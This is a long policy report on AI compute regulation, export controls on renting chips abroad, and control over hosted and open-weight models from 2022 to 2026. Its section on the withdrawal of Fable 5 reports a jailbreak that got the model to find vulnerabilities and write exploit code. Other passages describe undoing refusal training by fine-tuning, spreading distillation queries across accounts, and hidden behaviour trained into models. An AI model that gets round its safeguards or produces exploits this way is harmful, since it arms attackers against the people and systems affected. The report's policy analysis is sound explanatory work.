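Other laws still use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which 3,800 H100s could perform in 90 days. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

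California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027.

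These laws put the duties on developers, not cloud providers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Authorities depend heavily on what developers tell them about training computation. This hardly matters for a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, because the published estimate for it is 94 times the European threshold and 9 times the Californian one. It matters more for models near a threshold, since many models have no public estimate. A cloud provider's billing records could often show whether such a model crossed the threshold.

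### Ways round the checks

An AI developer could stay below a reporting threshold by training a model part of the way with one provider and then moving the weights to another. Some US bank customers similarly began splitting their deposits when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Heim and colleagues replied that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the computation used to train the largest existing model, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster available.

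That reply was sound in early 2024, when every known model had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it holds only if the threshold rises as training runs grow. By late 2026, a developer training a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, needed only two providers to stay below 10²⁶ at each.

Providers have better defences than the running total. They can measure how fast a customer uses computing power, because someone who rents 38,000 connected chips stands out on the first day. They could also compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they share, though Egan and Heim thought providers would first need guidance on competition law. Shell companies are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped a new US register of companies' real owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies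 from it.

A developer might also spread one training run over many sites. If one provider owns them all, it can see this in its records, although the 2023 order would have missed the run if each site was below the limit for a single data centre. A run spread over sites with many owners is a more serious problem. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on rented chips on three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. This showed that the method works for small models, but not that anyone could train a leading model this way unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues expected such efforts to remain very demanding even if the technique improved.

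Better algorithms make any fixed computing threshold less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Forethought's figures imply, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Sastry and colleagues replied that new abilities would still appear first where hardware was concentrated, leaving society time to prepare, for example by giving defenders early access to powerful models.

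This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs, but it offers only a delay. As budgets grow, more developers also cross the threshold, so a fixed threshold can cover too many companies and still miss dangerous older abilities. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

Customers who dislike the checks could go to a provider in another country. Companies had raised this problem before the 2024 draft. Heim and colleagues accepted that rules in only one country would push the riskiest projects elsewhere, and they proposed an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. They also discussed a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with similar checks.

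Such a club would have leverage while its members controlled the supply of the best chips, but it would cost chipmakers sales and give excluded countries more reason to build their own chips. The United States was not using that leverage for rented chips in 2025. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power once the United States had withdrawn a Biden-era rule.

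### Privacy, cost and concentrated power

Records of what people compute can reveal a lot about them, and companies fear that reports to a government could leak their trade secrets. The researchers mainly proposed to address this by exempting small customers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022. A scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only a few large companies that rent such chips. The cloud provider could run the checks with billing data it already has.

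This answer works for the researchers' scheme but not for the 2024 draft, under which providers would have collected identity documents from every foreign customer. European courts had already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could instead report customers in allied countries to those countries' governments.

Large companies can bear the cost of compliance most easily. Egan and Heim saw it as an advantage that their proposal would affect only well-resourced providers, and Microsoft had itself called for know-your-customer checks. However, Heim and colleagues warned that new duties could keep smaller providers out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. The paper by Sastry and colleagues had nineteen authors, five of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation. These ties are a reason to ask who would gain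 from each rule, though they do not make the argument wrong.

Governments would gain power too. An official who can order a provider to cut off a dangerous project could also target a political opponent, and a company might persuade the official to target a competitor. Sastry and colleagues recommended laws limiting what regulators may demand and from whom, public reports, and the right to challenge decisions in court. The 2024 draft instead relied on emergency powers, which a president can use against foreign customers only while a declared national emergency lasts.

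## Export controls and the remote use of chips, 2022 to 2026

From October 2022, a US company needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government refused applications by default. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Virginia, because the Commerce Department did not treat renting as exporting. In November 2026 the department extended its controls to large rentals overseas, but Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States.

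### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export rules cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or later move between foreign countries. Nvidia exports a chip when it ships one to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai can send its program to a chip in Malaysia and get the results back without the chip moving.

In January 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules. It repeated this view in 2014, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also allowed foreigners to use software on a US server without a licence, as long as they could not download it.

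The distinction works for many military goods, since a guidance chip is useful to a missile's maker only inside the missile. But a company that trains or runs an AI model wants the result of a calculation, which is the same wherever the chip is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He called remote access a feature of the earlier policy, not a loophole. Remote use is easier to stop, however, because a cloud provider can cut off a tenant, whereas a chip already in China is hard to take back.

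### The chip rules up to May 2026

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, such as the H800, that did arithmetic as fast as the originals but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule. It dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. The main threshold was 4,800, and the H100 and H800 each score about 15,800.

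From 17 November 2023 the licence requirement also applied, wherever the chips were delivered, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by sending chips to its subsidiary in Singapore, but it could still rent them there from a company that was not Chinese.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The rule would have given the US government a say over many large overseas data centres before their chips arrived, so it could have set conditions on their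 tenants. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

It did not repeal the text, however, so companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. The bureau answered part of this question only on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the 2023 requirement for companies based in China still applied to their subsidiaries abroad, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also reassured genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing use of chips if they otherwise followed the rules, and its guidance did not change the rules on rentals.

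In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some direct sales to China easier. It replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. One condition was that the Chinese buyer check who would use the chips remotely, which a data centre in Malaysia with chips faster than the H200 had no general duty to do.

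Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the roughly ten Chinese companies approved to buy them, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Chinese officials had discouraged the purchases in order to support domestic chipmakers.

### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Carnegie Endowment (2026), citing a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report for this case, adds that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had also used Nvidia chips abroad. ByteDance reportedly gained access to Blackwell chips through a Malaysian cloud company (Zuhair, *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*).

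Renting gave these companies faster chips than they could buy at home, without the risks of smuggling. Renting was also more predictable, according to Konstantin Pilz, co-author of a December 2026 report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group he founded.

That report estimated that about 13 per cent of China's remote access came from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounted for most of this share, with an estimated 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If those chips made up the whole 13 per cent, Chinese companies would be renting about 460,000 such chips worldwide, or 1.2 million H100e. China itself had around 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The comparison is very rough, because the estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but rentals are clearly large enough to matter.

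SemiAnalysis expected Chinese spending in the United States to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Even at $6 per chip-hour, 60,000 chips would cost only about $3 billion a year. SemiAnalysis may have included buildings or multiyear contracts, or ByteDance's total may be nearer the top of the range.

#### Megaspeed and the risk of diversion

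Renting chips overseas was legal, but a cloud company that buys chips in Singapore or Malaysia can also be a cover for smuggling. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. That sum would buy about 150,000 Hopper chips at about $30,000 each, though the true number was probably lower because imports often include whole servers. C4ADS could not clearly establish who ultimately owned the company and thought the owners might have ties to China.

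Rogelberg values the chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting at $7.5 billion or more. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The companies now need a licence to receive anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The case drew unusual attention because Huang had briefly lost his job at Nvidia over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

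The evidence of smuggling is stronger for the region as a whole. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz regards the gap as consistent with smuggling, though customs records can disagree for other reasons. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS had just six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

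By August 2026 the US government was also examining legal remote access to chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-weight model, Kimi K3, had drawn attention to this gap in the export controls.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the gap since April 2025, when members of the House introduced the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The department could then regulate the rental of chips even when no chips are shipped.

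The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House used a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The next day the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it appears to have stayed. The committee also has a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025.

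The bill passed the House by a wide margin but did not become law. The Senate committee publicly questioned Huang on the subject in December and was due to hear from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 17 December.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which applies at once and is open to public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. In an unusual arrangement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

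The rule still controls chips rather than rentals. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies a significant volume of computing power. "Chinese" has the same wide legal meaning as in the 2023 requirement. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Officials will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

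Chip sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. These know-your-customer checks resemble those researchers proposed from 2023, but they are meant to identify the nationality of a parent company rather than dangerous projects.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies to chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of a server's value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) considers some of the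 bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

#### What counts as significant

A volume of computing power is significant above 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about seven or eight times the limit. Renting 760 H100s at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $20 million a year, so the rule does not affect small businesses or individual researchers in China.

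The limit is too low for a leading training run. At 34 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the 2023 executive order. They would need more than a century to perform the number of operations estimated for training GPT-6 Astra.

It is still high enough to allow useful training. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, the open-weight model that matched GPT-4o in December 2024. A customer with 760 such chips could repeat that run in about five months, not counting the experiments that preceded it.

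Running a finished model takes even less computing power. Four racks of 72 GB200 chips each come to about 11.5 million TPP, just under the limit. By Epoch AI's calculation, they could run about 45,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 handling short requests. They would draw well under a megawatt, so nobody could pick out such a customer from satellite images or a power bill.

A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit at each of several data centres, so the rule adds up "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A training run spread over several sites would almost certainly count, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. The case is less clear for a company that runs separate copies of a model in separate countries. The sites might count as linked if the company's software sends each request to the least busy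 site, but might not if each site serves its own region. Morrison Foerster said companies should consider commenting on the threshold and on how sites are added up.

#### Recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. About half of Meta's AI compute goes to similar work, according to outside estimates.

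This part of the rule is also the hardest to check. The same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. Cloud providers usually cannot see a customer's code, so they would have to rely mainly on what the customer tells them, and the customer has an obvious reason to describe as much of its work as possible as recommendation.

#### Five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau chose these countries because it saw a higher risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consultation, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

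Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided that the supplier reports the shipments. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without applying, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a decision. The exception applies only to the country requirement, so the limit on remote access still applies if the US company rents more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese customer.

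The table shows how the requirements combine. "Chinese company" includes its subsidiaries abroad.

| Arrangement | Licence needed before November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| A US cloud company sends H100s to its own site in Malaysia for non-Chinese customers | No | No, but the supplier must report it |
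| A data centre in Japan rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company to train a language model | No | Yes |
| The same data centre rents it 5,000 H100s for a recommender system | No | No |
| The same data centre rents it 500 H100s, and no other Chinese customer uses the site | No | No, unless linked sites take the total over the limit |
| A data centre in Texas rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |

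The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It restored the licence requirements that had applied to three other groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Data centres in the United States

The November rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, although one passage refers to data centres "wherever located". The rule requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, which in US export regulations means a change of user or purpose within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas and the owner rents them to ByteDance, none of the three has taken place. The bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release to data centres "in third countries". Rogelberg also reports that the rule does not cover US sites.

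The exception is small so far. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May that Chinese companies preferred other countries because US agencies can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States. Some of ByteDance's US rentals may be unrelated to its AI laboratories, since it still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business.

But Chinese companies may rent more chips in the United States now that large rentals elsewhere need a licence. For a Chinese company that wants 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, renting them there is the easiest option. This shift would make the rentals easier for US authorities to monitor and stop, but it would not limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use. The Remote Access Security Act could also close this route, because it defines remote access by who uses an item, not by whether the item has left the country.

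### The first weeks

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is less than Anthropic agreed to pay for one year's use of SpaceXAI's data centres. Some of the delayed business may resume if the bureau grants licences. SemiAnalysis still expected the overseas capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease to double between 2026 and 2029.

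It also suggested that Chinese laboratories might train models in China and run them overseas. The rule would hinder this less than training overseas. Training needs thousands of connected chips, which the limit on linked sites makes hard to rent, but a company can divide the running of a model among many small sites. Running models overseas would also put them closer to foreign users. But to train in China, the laboratories would have to rely on slower Chinese chips, smuggled chips or whatever Nvidia products the two governments allow.

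The rule could also harm the five added countries. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the restrictions on serving Chinese customers could affect 750 billion baht of planned data centres. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

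### Can the United States enforce it?

The rule relies on thousands of private companies to discover facts that the US government has struggled to establish. Even C4ADS, which specialises in investigating illicit trade, could say only that Megaspeed's owners might have Chinese ties. A cloud company in Thailand has less reason to investigate its customers, because they are paying it. A Chinese company could rent chips through a local firm that appears independent, or through several that each rent fewer than 760 H100s.

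Pilz expected smugglers to turn to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as shipments to Southeast Asia became harder. None of these places is among the five countries for which almost every large purchase now needs a licence.

The bureau's one strong source of influence over data centres is the threat to cut off their future chip supplies. Operators replace or expand their hardware every few years, and Nvidia supplies most of it, so the threat can influence a company in Malaysia that no American court could reach. It can also make suppliers more cautious than the rule requires, since refusing every cloud company with Chinese customers is cheaper than investigating each one. The threat has much less effect on a company that Chinese owners set up for a single purchase and do not mind losing.

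How strictly the government enforces the controls will also depend on politics. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group compares a future in which Washington trades chip controls for Chinese concessions with one in which it enforces them strictly, and considers an outcome between the two more likely. The record of 2026 supports that expectation, since within eleven months the same administration made it easier to sell H200s to China and harder to rent H100s to Chinese companies in Japan.

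### Cost, and the push towards Chinese chips

US cloud companies lose revenue when customers leave, and those that spend more than their operating cash flow on data centres need that revenue. But AI chips have been scarce for much of 2026, so most providers could probably find other customers, at least while the shortage lasts. The loss would be greater for owners of Southeast Asian data centres built mainly for Chinese customers.

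A larger worry for US chipmakers is that customers who cannot rely on American hardware will adapt their software to Chinese chips and stay with them. ByteDance has begun to move in this direction. eWeek describes the shift as an adaptation to policy, not evidence that Chinese chips have caught up. Pilz said American chips were "still the best thing they can get their hands on".

Chinese developers cannot adequately replace rented chips in the short term, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. If they lose access to, say, a million H100e, they will mostly have to make do with less, by training smaller models or taking longer to train them.

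The result over five or ten years is harder to predict. Guaranteed customers would give Huawei and its rivals money and experience, but these do not replace the advanced manufacturing equipment that other export controls keep from them. Beijing was also already creating that demand by discouraging companies from buying H200s when Washington was willing to sell them. Some of the move to Chinese chips would therefore have happened even without controls on renting chips abroad.

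## Control over hosted models and downloadable weights, 2025 to 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, and the company withdrew both from all its customers the same day. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.6 in this way, because anyone who had downloaded its weights could keep running it. Controls on hosted models and weights limit which models people can run on the hardware that chip and cloud account rules allow them to use.

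### Why a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights

Every request to a hosted model goes to machines that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The developer can check the customer's account, refuse connections from certain countries and scan each request for forbidden subjects. It can also withdraw the model by shutting off access to it.

Anthropic used several of these controls when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on certain topics, such as cyberattacks. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards in some areas and was available only to a small group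 of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic kept the same two levels of access for the next versions in September, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Published weights can be downloaded as a file. The 4-bit weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour to download at one gigabit per second. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch. If it had published the model's weights, a great many people could have copied them by then.

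A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, or get round it with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that evades the model's safeguards. A company that hosts a model can respond to a new jailbreak by updating the safeguards for everyone, but someone running downloaded weights can ignore the update.

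### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

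The directive required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, and so treated access to a hosted model as an export (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). That is hard to reconcile with the department's older position that foreigners needed no licence to use software on US servers.

The concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Its researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that the examples it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if applied as a general standard. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*,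 reprinted this part of the statement, in which Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress created it. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which the order harmed.

Access returned in stages. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. By 27 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had cleared it for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Mythos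 5 was still available only to US organisations the government had approved.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A filter therefore works much better if the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, which reduces their privacy.

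The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that the withdrawal made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same ability, an attacker could have used one of them instead.

### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

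On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a news report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. The delay was therefore about 12 days.

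Critics with quite different politics said this was effectively licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order as a preapproval system that companies could not really refuse. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the limits on GPT-5.6 showed the government was not singling out Anthropic. Lutnick's wording supports the critics, since he said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

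The argument against that description is legal. A June analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) made the opposite complaint, that the order set up a useful structure but failed to make it compulsory. It was written a week before the government used export law against Anthropic.

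The dispute is about what happens to a developer that refuses a government request. The United States does not formally license AI models, because no general rule requires approval before release. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, which made a request from the same government difficult to turn down. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July 2026. It is harder to judge whether the term still fits, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and has not published it.

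In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent support for calling the framework licensing. In September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the legal group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain information about the framework. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any in early November.

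Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that nobody could tell whether the June order was motivated by safety concerns or dislike of the company. Published criteria and a right of appeal would let a court check whether such an order was justified, though they would not remove that suspicion.

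### Kimi K3.1 Pro: changing a model before publication

A developer that intends to publish weights has to limit misuse before release. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

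The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but its predecessor had failed 67 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still published a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason so much of this ability remained is that finding flaws in software draws on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for ordinary work.

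Leaving material out of a model's training data should be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusals. But much of the writing about hacking is public, and a capable group could collect it and fine-tune the model on it.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. For the 12 days before that, it could still have withdrawn the model if outside testers had found something alarming. On 3 December, the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

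### Rules on published weights

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the US framework for early government access excludes open models. The framework relies on developers' cooperation, which Washington is unlikely to get from laboratories in China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had also exempted published weights, although it controlled exports of some closed weights.

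New American limits would face constitutional problems. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to impose them. One open question is whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. In 2000, in a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that it protects source code. But people write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers produced by a training program. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

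US officials have threatened action against Chinese models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions are "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare, which also mentions liability for companies that host the models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to those who want to run such models.

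American businesses already depend on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

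A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send any data to China. The remaining risks are hidden behaviour the developer trained into the model and reliance on a foreign supplier for the next version. Banning government contractors from using Chinese models addresses both risks where they matter most. The government can enforce the ban by writing it into contracts and inspecting contractors' systems. The ban would not affect criminals who download the same weights.

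### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In its original form, the smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. A competitor usually cannot see a hosted model's full probabilities, so it sends the model many questions, records the text of its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

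Collecting a model's answers for distillation costs little. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, plus a charge for the questions. Those answers would total a billion tokens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. Distillation at this scale teaches an already trained model how a better one handles certain kinds of task, such as finding an error in a long program, but it does not replace ordinary training.

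Distillation weakens control over hosted models because the teacher model's owner cannot withdraw what the student model has learned. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, people the owner would have refused as customers can use a similar ability. The owner can look for accounts that send unusually many systematic questions, but a distiller can spread the questions over many accounts so that each looks like a normal business account. Restricting access to a small group works better. A competitor without access to Mythos 5 cannot copy its answers, and Fable 5's safeguards block many of the answers on cyberattacks that a distiller might want.

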